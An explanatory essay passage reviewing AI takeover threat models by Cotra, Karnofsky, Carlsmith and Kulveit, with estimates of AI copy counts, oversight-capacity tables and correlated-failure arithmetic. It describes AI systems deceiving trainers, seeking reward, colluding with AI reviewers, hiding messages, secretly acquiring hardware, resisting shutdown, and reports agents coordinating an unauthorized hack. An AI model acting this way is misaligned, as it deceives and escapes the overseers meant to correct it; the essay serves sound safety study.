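A commenter called TurnTrout asked why training would make an AI want reward, and pointed out that some neuroscientists know they could stimulate the reward centres of their own brains but don't. Cotra replied that she was making a claim about behaviour and was agnostic about what Alex would ultimately value. She expects training to select models that work out how to get the most reward, whatever their reasons.

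This answers only part of the objection. A model could chase high scores during training but care about something else after release, and then it would have no reason to seize the computers that store its scores. Cotra argues that it would probably want control anyway. She compares the copies of Alex to an advanced alien species that people are trying to control by deciding which aliens survive and using rewards to alter their minds. Whatever the aliens want, they could probably get more of it if people stopped doing this.

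Cotra accepts that Alex might be an exception and want people to stay in charge. But it would still have had to lie and manipulate people in training to get the best scores, as would a model with almost any other goal. Magma therefore couldn't tell from the scores which kind of model it had produced.

Moral limits might also hold Alex back, much as Thorstad's values would stop him from robbing a bank. Few people are psychopaths, so perhaps few AI systems would be willing to do great harm. Cotra thinks people wouldn't need to be psychopaths to rebel against near-total control by a group with different values. Alex might try to limit the damage, but she thinks only a very extreme form of rule-following would lead it to leave people fully in control.

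The comparison with a captive population may be the weakest step in Cotra's argument, because it assumes that Alex has interests of its own that human control frustrates, which is close to what Thorstad disputes. Cotra said she could change her mind if she saw a stronger argument that models carry habits rather than goals from training into deployment. A model with a habit of giving pleasing answers might keep giving them even if it had the chance to seize a data centre.

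An AI could also seek control without killing everyone. When a commenter asked why a godlike AI would bother to take over from humans, who would be as weak as ants by comparison, Cotra replied that she was thinking of an earlier stage, when people could still destroy the data centres it ran on. The AI would have to prevent that, probably with some violence, but it might then leave the Earth alone.

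### How agents pursue ratings now

Models can now do much more of what Cotra described, and the evidence supports some of her predictions. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes "apparent-success-seeking", a tendency of models to try to appear to have done well on many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other aims. The post reports this mostly in hard work that is difficult to check, as Cotra's argument would predict. But it also attributes much of the behaviour to a mix of motives that happened to do well in training. A model with such motives might often exaggerate its results without planning to stop people from changing its scores.

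Researchers have found enough related cases to sort them into types. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* distinguishes models that exploit the training signal from models whose answers or explanations don't match their internal reasoning. Alex would do both, but a model can do one without the other.

Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and helped with its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation found that OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This makes it more plausible that copies of Alex could work together against their developer's wishes. But people discovered the hack and could respond, so for Alex it would have been a failure.

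Companies often look for misconduct by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This works best if the model is never rewarded for reasoning that looks good, but companies can easily do this by accident. Google's mistaken penalty was one example. Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8 per cent of its Claude Mythos model's written reasoning to the system that assigns rewards, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected two earlier models, and the company took a long time to notice it.

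OpenAI made a similar mistake. In some of its training, the models that graded other models' work could also see the reasoning behind that work. OpenAI looked for signs that this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring and concluded that it had not. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with this analysis. These accidents gave models a reason to hide their intentions, as Magma's penalties would, but OpenAI's results suggest that models don't always act on such a reason.

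### Whether visible failures would lead to better methods

A real company that caught its AI trying to seize power might do much more than penalise it. Cotra agrees that better methods may exist, such as examining a model's internal workings for signs of bad motives, rewarding it for following honest procedures even when the results are poor, or training several different kinds of models to check one another. Jérémy Scheurer, a commenter, asked whether she had given up on her earlier proposals for supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors. Cotra said she was still fairly optimistic about them, and had deliberately considered naive methods here so she could later compare better ones with them.

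Cotra worries that companies won't switch in time. Models like Alex could cure diseases and make their owners rich, and a country that fell behind might be at a military disadvantage. These incentives would push people to interpret unclear evidence optimistically. Those who fear a takeover would treat each small failure as a warning, while others would point out how easily researchers had fixed it. She thinks this disagreement could last for years.

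In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic took more safety precautions than Magma. OpenAI slowed its development of new models after a series of incidents in which AI agents had acted without permission. TechSpot reported that the company also planned extra monitoring, which might use about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

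Anthropic argued at the time that its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training too. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. They could return to their old jobs only after their team met security standards.

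Meanwhile, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow down the most advanced AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought the letter had led directly to the pauses. But neither company stopped, and both were also trying not to slow down so much that customers would leave for a competitor.

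Cotra's assumption of a naive safety effort therefore doesn't describe either company in 2026, and both raced forward less than Magma would have. Anthropic's change of course is less reassuring, because the company had seemed confident in its safeguards until shortly before it paused. The pauses also applied mainly to training and new releases. Magma loses control by giving more and more work to a model it has already released, so it would also have to limit that work.

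## Karnofsky: human-level systems that outnumber the people overseeing them

Cotra's Alex gets out of control partly because its overseers can't follow its work. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thinks AI systems could overpower people even if they were no smarter than humans. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a June 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do roughly what a person can do working remotely from a computer. He argues that there could soon be enough copies of it to rival humanity in numbers and resources.

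Karnofsky supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He leaves aside why the systems would do this and asks only whether they would succeed, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He compares the systems to a huge, fast-growing group of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

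### The number of copies

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, and a developer that has just finished training still has the hardware. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. These figures come from an earlier report by Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI would need.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each.

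The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If the hardware needed a year to train the system, it could run 317 million copies, or about 1.3 billion if it needed only three months.

Karnofsky's estimate of the number of copies is more than a thousand times the number of people who work at Google, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He treats it as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Their number could then quickly reach the billions.

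The inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky chose them to fit human-level AI arriving around 2036, and he assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Using the report's estimate for that input alone would cut the result to about 32 million copies. But he says that using all the report's central assumptions would give a higher number than his.

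### The same sum with real hardware

The research group Epoch AI made a similar calculation for a real company in October 2025. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts from the hardware OpenAI was using to run its models. That hardware could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day, which would support about 1.2 million copies at Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs.

Epoch AI preferred to count tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. The number of workers this represents depends on how many tokens equal one person's working day:

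| Basis for comparison | Tokens per working day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| How fast people think | 240,000 | 80 million |
| What GPT-5 uses on software tasks that take people an hour, times eight | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks GPT-5 could do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees with them.

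OpenAI soon had more hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 the company used computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, and that about half of what it used that year went to running models. At the same number of workers per chip, that would be nearly 13 million workers.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents all the AI hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run. The range is 33 to 171 million at once using the best current models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Working day and night, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

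Karnofsky's figure of 317 million is therefore still two to ten times too high for the best models, even if all the world's new hardware ran nothing else, and he was describing a single developer, which would have only part of that hardware. But the gap could close quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents had grown much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

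Counting the copies also leaves out their speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6 per cent of its computing power. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people. Overseers would have fewer copies to watch than if there were 50 million working at human speed, but a fiftieth of the time to react.

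### How much people could check

Karnofsky's essay is mainly about whether people could win a fight against AI systems, but the systems' large numbers would make them harder to correct long before any fight began. Suppose, for illustration, that 7 million copies each take 20 actions a day that somebody should check. Suppose also that there are 10,000 human reviewers, roughly Epoch AI's figure for everyone employed at the leading AI labs, and that each can check 100 actions a day. In this example, the number of copies grows 4.6-fold a year, and the number of reviewers grows 50% a year.

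| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 7 million | 32 million | 148 million |
| Actions to check each day | 140 million | 644 million | 3 billion |
| Human reviewers | 10,000 | 15,000 | 22,500 |
| Actions they can check each day | 1 million | 1.5 million | 2.25 million |
| Share checked | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.08% |

Checking one action in 140 is enough to catch common misconduct. If the copies took 500 harmful actions, random checks would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one. Because the copies are so alike, that one case might reveal a flaw in all of them. Two years later, the chance of checking at least one of 500 harmful actions would be down to 32 per cent. Both figures assume that reviewers recognise a harmful action when they see it.

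Random checks are much worse at catching something rare. Even at the start, they would have only a 0.7 per cent chance of including a single harmful action. As in Christiano's account, the AI systems in the Cold Takes essay mostly wait for a chance to win. Some get caught stealing or lying, but not often enough for the world to stop using AI.

### Using AI to check AI

If people can't check everything, they will need AI reviewers. In the example, one AI reviewer for every ten copies could cover all the work if each checked 200 actions a day, and the ratio could stay the same as the number of copies grew. But people would still have to check the actions that the reviewers flagged. If the reviewers wrongly flagged one action in a thousand, there would be 140,000 false alarms a day at the start and about 3 million after two years, which is more than people could check.

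In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (August 2022), Karnofsky proposed such "checks and balances" and discussed how they might fail. If one AI accuses another of deception, people have to decide which to believe. The arguments may be too hard for them to follow, or the more persuasive AI may be the dishonest one. He suggested training some reviewers to report only especially important problems, so that a single warning would probably be real. Many disputes that nobody could settle would still be good evidence that something was seriously wrong.

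An AI reviewer may also think like the system it checks, which could help it notice opportunities for deception that no person would see. But, as Cotra warned, both may have the same flaw. If three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions independently, all three will miss only 0.1 per cent. If they also share a blind spot that covers 5 per cent of harmful actions, and miss the rest at the same rate as before, all three will miss about 5.1 per cent, and adding a fourth reviewer would hardly help.

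Karnofsky therefore wants developers to use reviewers with different abilities and incentives. He also worries that AI systems could make deals in which a reviewer keeps quiet and gives up a reward today, expecting a more powerful AI to reward it later. He considers it a major open question whether such deals would ruin the whole approach.

### What a careful developer could do first

The August essay uses Magma, the company in Cotra's story, and assumes she is right about where ordinary training would lead. Magma expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. It then has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar.

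Karnofsky thinks Magma could use that time to break difficult tasks into parts that people can judge, and to search for situations in which its models misbehave. It could also build deliberately limited systems, such as ones that don't plan far ahead, and use them to find security holes and check stronger models. He thinks it should sometimes re-examine code that has already passed review, with a hundred times the usual effort.

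If such an audit found deception, Karnofsky thinks Magma should conclude that its methods aren't working, look for fundamentally better ones and warn other developers. He doesn't think it should just penalise the model and carry on, as it does in Cotra's story.

He also suggests offering an AI unusual incentives to reveal what it wants. To explain why this might work, he imagines people who are about to build a utopia across the galaxy when they discover that they live in a simulation. Their programmers had hoped they would choose to stay on Earth, but promise to let them have their utopia for millions of years if they prefer it. The people could pretend to want to stay, hoping that the programmers would then release a similar AI into the outside world, where it could build an even bigger utopia. Karnofsky thinks they would probably take the offer, which would warn the programmers about what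 they really wanted. Magma would have to offer its AI enough to make revealing its aims worthwhile, and the AI would have to believe the offer.

Karnofsky is more hopeful if each new system is only slightly more capable than the ones supervising it. Magma could arrange this by running a powerful new program on relatively little computing power. It could limit the number of copies for the same reason. In the review example, 10,000 people could check everything that 50,000 copies did, so a developer that insisted on full human review could use less than 1 per cent of the 7 million copies its hardware can run. It would give up most of the hardware's commercial value, while its competitors might not.

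More AI workers can't speed up every kind of safety work. Patching a security hole may be quick, but building a secure operating system could take much longer. Karnofsky thought a takeover in this scenario was a serious risk but not inevitable, and he had little sympathy for estimates of its probability below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent.

### Whether people could switch the copies off

One objection, strong at first, is that every copy needs hardware, which people control. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that a single Amazon site in Indiana gave Anthropic computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 40 per cent of the total Anthropic used. Karnofsky agrees that if AI systems were obviously trying to defeat humanity, people could shut down or attack the few places where most of the servers were.

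He expects the AI systems to prepare for this by secretly gaining control of hardware. They could get people to rent servers for them, or fake a company's records, as Alex could. They would have plenty of hardware to choose from, since Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

A small hidden site, however, would not hold nearly as many AIs as there are humans. At Epoch AI's median rate for OpenAI, hardware equal to 1,000 H100s would run about 15,000 digital workers, roughly the workforce of a large company, though Epoch's estimates range from about 800 to 600,000. A group of 15,000 would have to grow enormously, or win over AI systems elsewhere, before its numbers gave it much of an advantage, and people might notice it before then.

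The danger remains even if developers run only a few copies. Karnofsky considers a world that uses human-level AI on only a tiny part of its hardware, and quotes Shulman's description of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could copy itself a few times, earn money and rent more servers, with little competition for them. Developers who deploy AI slowly would therefore still have to worry about how much hardware was available to anyone who could pay.

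### Whether the copies would be on the same side

Ngo argued that AI systems should police one another. For Karnofsky, what matters is how AIs compare with humans in total number and resources. That comparison matters only if the AI systems side with one another against people. Karnofsky started by assuming that they would, and no calculation about hardware can show it. Billions of people share the planet without acting as one group. Copies of a single model are much more alike than people are, but they would still have to coordinate.

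If only a tenth of the 317 million AI copies Karnofsky describes wanted to take over, they would face about 285 million that didn't. Honest AI reviewers can be copied as fast as the systems they check, and Karnofsky hopes that automated alignment research could keep pace with AI's growing abilities. More AI systems would then make people safer, provided that most were honest and people could tell which ones to trust.

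Large numbers of AI systems may also achieve less than Karnofsky's comparison with a human population suggests. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, summarised on Epoch AI's website, argues that even with millions of AI researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide up their work and combine the results. Difficulty with either step would slow both AI systems trying to develop weapons in secret and honest ones trying to solve alignment before it is too late.

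## Carlsmith's four kinds of decisive advantage

Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems would work together. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (June 2024), Carlsmith asks how much depends on that assumption. He extends the idea of a decisive strategic advantage from a single AI to groups of AIs, including groups whose members never communicate, and describes four situations in which a first critical try could occur.

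### What makes a try critical

An action based on an assumption is a critical try for that assumption if people could not recover from its being false. Carlsmith's example is taking a sip from a new bottle of water. Someone who drinks poison never gets to learn from the mistake, but nobody worries about this because bottled water almost never contains poison. A small experiment near a supervolcano might also, in principle, set off an eruption that kills everyone. If the evidence suggests that this is extremely unlikely, being unable to learn from the failure isn't a strong reason to worry.

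The same is true of every existential risk, since by definition nobody gets a second chance. To show that AI is especially dangerous, someone also has to show that failure is reasonably likely.

People can still learn from failures they survive, and they sometimes get something very difficult right the first time, as with the Moon landing. They usually do this by practising with less at stake, in conditions similar enough to the real thing. Carlsmith thinks the core worry about AI is that such practice won't teach people enough, perhaps because the AI will be working against their attempts to understand it. But someone could accept that there will be a first critical try and still expect people to be well prepared for it.

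He also thinks the phrase "get it right" can mislead, because surviving a critical try may not require any particular skill. Someone might think the experiment has a 10 per cent chance of setting off the volcano when in fact the volcano would not erupt however badly they did the experiment. Similarly, a developer might not know whether its AI is only pretending to be aligned. If ordinary training never produces such pretence, the developer will be fine without having learned how to prevent it, though going ahead without knowing would still be extremely frightening.

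Before people depend on an AI's motives, developers depend on the claim that it couldn't take over if it tried. Carlsmith counts relying on that claim as a critical try too, because a developer could be wrong about what its AI can do.

### The four kinds

Carlsmith defines each kind of advantage by what would happen if the AIs acted, so a group of AIs could have such an advantage even if none of them ever misbehaved.

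| Kind of advantage | Definition | What brings disaster | How people could avoid the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over if it tried, without help from other AIs | That AI tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough compared with each AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs would succeed if they tried to take over together, and they are able to coordinate | All of them try, and they coordinate | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, or prevent AIs from coordinating |
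| Short-term correlation | If a group of AIs all sought power in harmful ways within a fairly short time, nearly all humans would lose power, even without coordination | All of them seek power within that time | Very difficult, because preventing coordination isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but within a fairly long time | All of them seek power within that time | Notice and correct each case before too many others follow |

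Carlsmith admits that the last two kinds stretch the word "strategic", because AIs that act separately don't share a strategy. A commenter pointed out that people could lose control without any AI or group of AIs gaining an advantage.

### Ten companies and ten AI systems

In a hypothetical case, ten companies have each separately built an AI system. The systems run power grids, banks, ports, armies and other things people depend on.

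In the unilateral case, System 1 is so far ahead that it could defeat humanity and the other nine systems, even if those nine are perfectly aligned. People are then safe only if System 1 chooses not to try.

System 1 may consist of millions of copies. Carlsmith would generally count them as one agent if they came from the same original system and were working towards the same result, but not if each copy cared only about what happened to itself. He compares them to a person's clones, who would have separate interests if the person was selfish but the same aims if the person was altruistic. Karnofsky's 317 million copies could therefore be one agent or 317 million, depending on their goals. Two companies' systems would remain separate agents even if they happened to have similar goals.

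Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any AI or human from ever having a unilateral advantage. They would need to keep power widely distributed and keep improving their defences. This would be hard if one AI started far ahead, or could copy and improve itself faster than everyone else could respond.

Garriga-Alonso, whom Transformer quotes, thinks new models require too much capital for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage. He concludes that people can fail at alignment many times and still be all right. His argument is a good reason to doubt the unilateral case, but it doesn't rule out the other three. Even if none of ten companies could afford a large lead, their ten systems together could control enough to overpower humanity.

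For the other cases, suppose no system could win alone, but people would permanently lose control if any five systems had seized what they run and people hadn't yet taken it back. In the coordination case, the systems can communicate and agree on a plan, and disaster requires at least five of them to join it.

In the short-term correlation case, the systems cannot coordinate, but five of them try to seize power in the same week. People could have dealt with one or two of these attempts, but not all five. The systems needn't be on the same side. Two might fight each other for a data centre, and people would lose control of it to whichever one won.

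In the long-term case, the five attempts happen over many months, and the outcome depends on how quickly people can correct each one. Suppose the attempts come two months apart. If people need one month to regain control of a system, they never face more than one at a time. If they need nine months, all five systems will be out of control eight months after the first attempt. In Carlsmith's own example, an AI escapes and spreads through servers in one country, and later a different AI does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing about the first. People have a much better chance if the second escape comes six months later than if it comes a few days later.

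Carlsmith thinks the long-term case would be more worrying than the short-term one if it arose, because even loosely connected failures could add up to a disaster. But it is easier to avoid, since people have longer to respond. If they couldn't recover from five failures spread over a year, they probably couldn't recover from five in a week either. People could therefore become vulnerable to a short burst of failures before they become vulnerable to a slow series.

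Several AIs together could also reach either stage before any single AI could take over, because their combined power is greater than that of any one of them. The first critical try might therefore come earlier in Carlsmith's broader sense than in Yudkowsky's. It would also be easier to survive, because several systems would have to fail instead of one.

### How restraining one AI can strengthen a group

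Preventing the unilateral case may lead people into the coordination case. Carlsmith argues that at some point developers will build an AI, Agent A, so powerful that people can stop it from having a decisive advantage only by using other powerful AIs. They might need one superintelligent AI to defend against another's hacking, supervise another's work, or fight another's army. If people need Agents B, C and D to hold back A, all four might be able to take over by working together.

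If people can't stop A without help from B, C and D, it might be enough for those three to stand aside, without attacking anyone.

Carlsmith thinks people will probably come to depend on AIs in this way if development continues unabated, but he describes several ways they might avoid it:

- Some of the defence could come from AI that isn't an agent, such as a program that finds security holes but doesn't pursue plans of its own.
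- People could use ordinary tools whose properties they can check for themselves.
- In some areas, defending may be much easier than attacking.
- People could do part of the work, perhaps including "augmented" people such as detailed computer emulations of human brains.

Even if people do need B, C and D, the four AIs might be unable to coordinate, for example because they have no private way to communicate. Carlsmith thinks that preventing coordination could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, and that researchers have neglected it. He expects coordination to be difficult to prevent among highly superintelligent AIs, particularly where people can't understand what the AIs are doing.

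Cutting off communication between AIs may not stop them from coordinating. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (August 2025), Carlsmith discusses building one AI agent from several parts, so that people can read what the parts write to each other. The parts might hide messages in that text, or coordinate without messages because each could work out how the others were likely to reason.

Groups of people already have something like a coordination advantage, at least within a single country. An army could often overthrow its own government if enough soldiers agreed. Carlsmith asks how much people's comfort with such groups depends on the members' good motives, and how much depends on other things that may not apply to AI. For example, a soldier who wants to start a coup can't easily tell who would join, but an AI might be able to predict very well what a similar AI would do.

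One commenter thought this reasoning assumed too much about what AI would be like. They argued that someone decades ago might have feared that the assistants in everybody's phones would take over the world, but nobody now worries that Siri will coordinate to give everyone wrong directions. Someone replied that Siri isn't capable of threatening coordination, but conceded that by the time AIs are, people may understand how they work well enough not to worry. The comparison with Siri has become weaker since OpenAI's agents coordinated their hack of Hugging Face, although those agents were far from able to disempower humanity.

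### When the same cause affects every system

Suppose each of the ten systems has a 10 per cent chance of seeking power when it gets the opportunity. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten do so is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. Now suppose the companies all copied the same training method, which has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes every system seek power. If nothing else would make them do so, the chance that all ten do is 10 per cent.

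Each system's chance of misbehaving is the same in both examples. A company could therefore know exactly how likely its own system was to misbehave without knowing how likely all ten were to misbehave together.

How much the difference matters depends on how many systems have to seek power before people lose control:

| Systems needed for disaster | Chance if they are independent | Chance if one shared cause affects all ten |
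|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 7% | 10% |
| At least 5 | 0.16% | 10% |
| All 10 | 0.00000001% | 10% |

The first row describes a world in which any of the ten systems could take over alone. In that world, people would be safer if the systems were all alike, because ten independent systems create ten separate chances of disaster. When disaster requires three or more systems, people are safer if the systems are independent.

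Even a small chance of a shared flaw can account for most of the danger. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that makes all ten systems seek power, and that the systems otherwise fail independently. If each system's overall chance of seeking power is still 10 per cent, the chance that at least five do so rises from 0.16 per cent to about 2.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the shared flaw.

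Carlsmith doesn't estimate how correlated AIs' choices to seek power would be. He thinks it very unlikely that they would all choose to do so at exactly the same moment without coordinating, but he worries more about them all doing so within a longer period. A shared cause could also bring their choices closer together in time. Like Christiano, he thinks a war or natural disaster could give many AIs a better chance of success at the same time.

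The first AI to seek power could have a similar effect. Its attempt might disrupt society enough for other AIs to succeed. If people caught it and tightened their control over AI, the others would be in a weaker position, so they might act before that happened. They might also want a share of whatever it won, and some could even join its rebellion as allies, as in Christiano's cascade. Another commenter thought practically any outside event could prompt enough AIs to act, if they all started seeking power as soon as they noticed the event.

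Building the ten systems differently would therefore help only with some of these causes. It would make them less likely to share a training flaw, but they could all still see that a war had started or that another system had rebelled.

### Why there may be no exact first moment

As Carlsmith noted of the standard version, the chance of a successful takeover may rise from one AI to the next with no exact first moment. Suppose a company releases five versions of its system, which would have a 1, 5, 20, 50 and 90 per cent chance of succeeding if they tried to take over. If each version has an independent 10 per cent chance of trying, and the company carries on after any failed attempt, the chance that one of them takes over is about 16 per cent.

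It's unclear which release should count as the first critical try. The fourth release is the first with an even chance of success, but the first three carry a combined risk of about 2.6 per cent, much more than most people would accept.

When several AIs are involved, the chance of success also depends on how many of them act and how quickly people respond. A company could measure its own system's abilities perfectly and still not know whether that system was part of a group with a decisive advantage.

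### From safe tests to dangerous opportunities

By 2025 Carlsmith was writing mainly about how people could get through a critical try. In the August essay, Carlsmith describes the main difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI on safe inputs, situations where it has no real chance of seizing power, but they also need it to behave well on dangerous inputs, where it does. They can't test this directly, just as Magma couldn't safely give Alex a real chance to take over.

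After the first leap from safe to dangerous inputs, people will have to make further leaps to new kinds of dangerous input, so getting the first one right isn't enough. Carlsmith thinks an early success could make the later leaps easier. It would be evidence that the developers' approach worked, and the AI they had made safe could help them prepare for the next leap. If each of five leaps has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, people have a 59 per cent chance of surviving all five. If every success halves the risk of the next leap, their chance rises to 82 per cent.

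Carlsmith doesn't think the leap is always difficult. He is confident that his best friend, Bob, wouldn't kill him given the chance, even though Bob may never have had one. An AI also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one.

With advanced AI, though, he sees several problems that make the leap harder. Like Cotra, he worries that people may be unable to judge complicated work, and that an AI might deliberately mislead its testers. People may also recognise bad behaviour and still fail to get rid of it. For example, developers in 2025 couldn't reliably stop users from tricking chatbots into breaking their rules, although the chatbots were capable of refusing. Some behaviour is also impossible to test in advance, such as how an AI would act if it were much more intelligent, and people don't understand the internal workings of AI systems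 well enough to predict it.

Safe tests will also become rarer as AI improves, unless people get equally good at limiting what it can do. For example, even a long conversation with a superintelligence might be dangerous if it were very good at manipulating people.

Carlsmith thinks deliberate deception leaves the least room for error. An AI that sometimes cheats on its work might still refuse to take over the world. But if an AI is behaving well only so that people will give it a chance to seize power, those people are in serious trouble once they give it that chance.

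The group cases add another problem, because the danger can depend on what other AIs are doing. In the ten-system example, a company could safely test System 1 while the other nine were working normally. But if four others had already rebelled, System 1 would be choosing whether to become the fifth, and that choice would decide whether people lost control. To find out what System 1 would do in that situation, the company would have to fake a rebellion well enough to convince it.

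### Whether an AI's motives have to be exactly right

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives. They say that such an AI would most want a world that people would consider almost worthless, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and create it. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), agrees that the drives may well be strange, but he doesn't think this is enough to show that people will fail on the "first safety-critical try".

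Carlsmith argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, not one that they would trust to run the universe. This leaves more room for imperfect motives. He compares such an AI to programs that recognise pictures of cats. These programs don't work quite as human vision does, and they can be fooled by some pictures that wouldn't fool a person, but they can still be reliable enough to use on pictures unlike those in their training. Recognising which actions fit an instruction, and choosing one of them, might be a similar task, provided the training data is accurate and the AI isn't deceiving anyone.

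Carlsmith agrees that the standard has to be far higher for an AI that could destroy the world. A program may be very useful even if it gets one picture in a thousand wrong, but it would be a catastrophe if an AI used just one of a thousand chances to take over.

The jump from safe to dangerous inputs might also be smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it had no way to seize power, then test it thoroughly at its new level before using it for anything important. They could also keep checking a random sample of its work. If the AI couldn't tell checked tasks from unchecked ones, it could have a real chance to misbehave without being in an unfamiliar situation. This would help more against an AI that behaves strangely in new situations than against one willing to gamble that nobody would check.

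Carlsmith thinks that if future AIs follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025 did, people can get a great deal of useful work from them, including work on alignment. A few copies might still go rogue in very odd situations, but people could use the vast majority of the others to deal with them. This depends on the failures being mostly independent. If a war or a shared flaw affected most of the copies at once, people would lose the AIs' help just when they needed it.

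Carlsmith still considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down chances to take power. If people have to do this with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to a safer approach.

### Repeated limits on AI development

Carlsmith returned to the need for repeated tries in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity after joining Anthropic. He argues that at every stage people need enough time to make sure the next generation of AIs won't destroy humanity. He prefers limits that apply again at each new level of ability, with a realistic way for developers to meet the safety standards and move on. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause in which researchers make a lot of progress on alignment and then race as before.

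Carlsmith also considers whether two countries racing to build superintelligence would fail for the same reasons. In his example, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if your country builds it alone and a 60 per cent chance if your rival does. If neither rushes, the risk might fall to 10 per cent. He doesn't calculate the risk if both build it, but it depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose either country's failure would kill everyone. The total risk would then be 60 per cent if your project could fail only when your rival's did, and 80 per cent if the failures were independent.

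If a country expects its rival to race, racing too would then raise the risk of extinction by up to 20 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks this could make going slowly the best choice for both countries, even without an agreement, if winning wasn't worth the extra danger. But he warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless of what its rival does.

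## Gradual disempowerment: losing control without any attempt at takeover

All four of Carlsmith's cases lead to disaster only if AI systems seek power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control even if no AI tries to take it. AI only has to become a better or cheaper replacement for people in nearly everything they do, including work, government, art and even friendship. This could happen through small improvements alone.

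This is the gradual account furthest from Yudkowsky's, because it doesn't require any AI to attack. It resembles Part I of Christiano's essay, but the AI systems it describes may be much better behaved. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that people could lose control even if every AI faithfully served the person or group operating it.

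### Why it matters that institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures have kept serving people only because they needed people to thrive. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers. As Duvenaud puts it, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." People can also vote or refuse to buy things, but these forms of control may weaken once people are no longer needed for anything else.

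In the economy, people lose their jobs and can't find new ones. Economists often reply that it will always be profitable to employ people for something, even if machines are better at everything. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but thinks employing people could cost more than their work is worth. Suppose a person's work is worth $6 an hour to a company, but checking it and making faster machines wait for it costs $8. The company would lose $2 an hour even if the person worked for nothing. Duvenaud expects that letting a human surgeon operate will eventually look irresponsible. A company that kept its human staff out of loyalty would lose business to competitors that didn't.

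A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to look after its citizens, and they have less power to make it do so. A strike by half of all workers would cut a government's revenue by 30 per cent if taxes on wages provided 60 per cent of it, but by only 2 per cent if they provided 4 per cent. Duvenaud adds that unemployed citizens would have plenty of time to campaign for larger state payments, which might be their only way to get richer. A government could find this so disruptive that it took away their influence.

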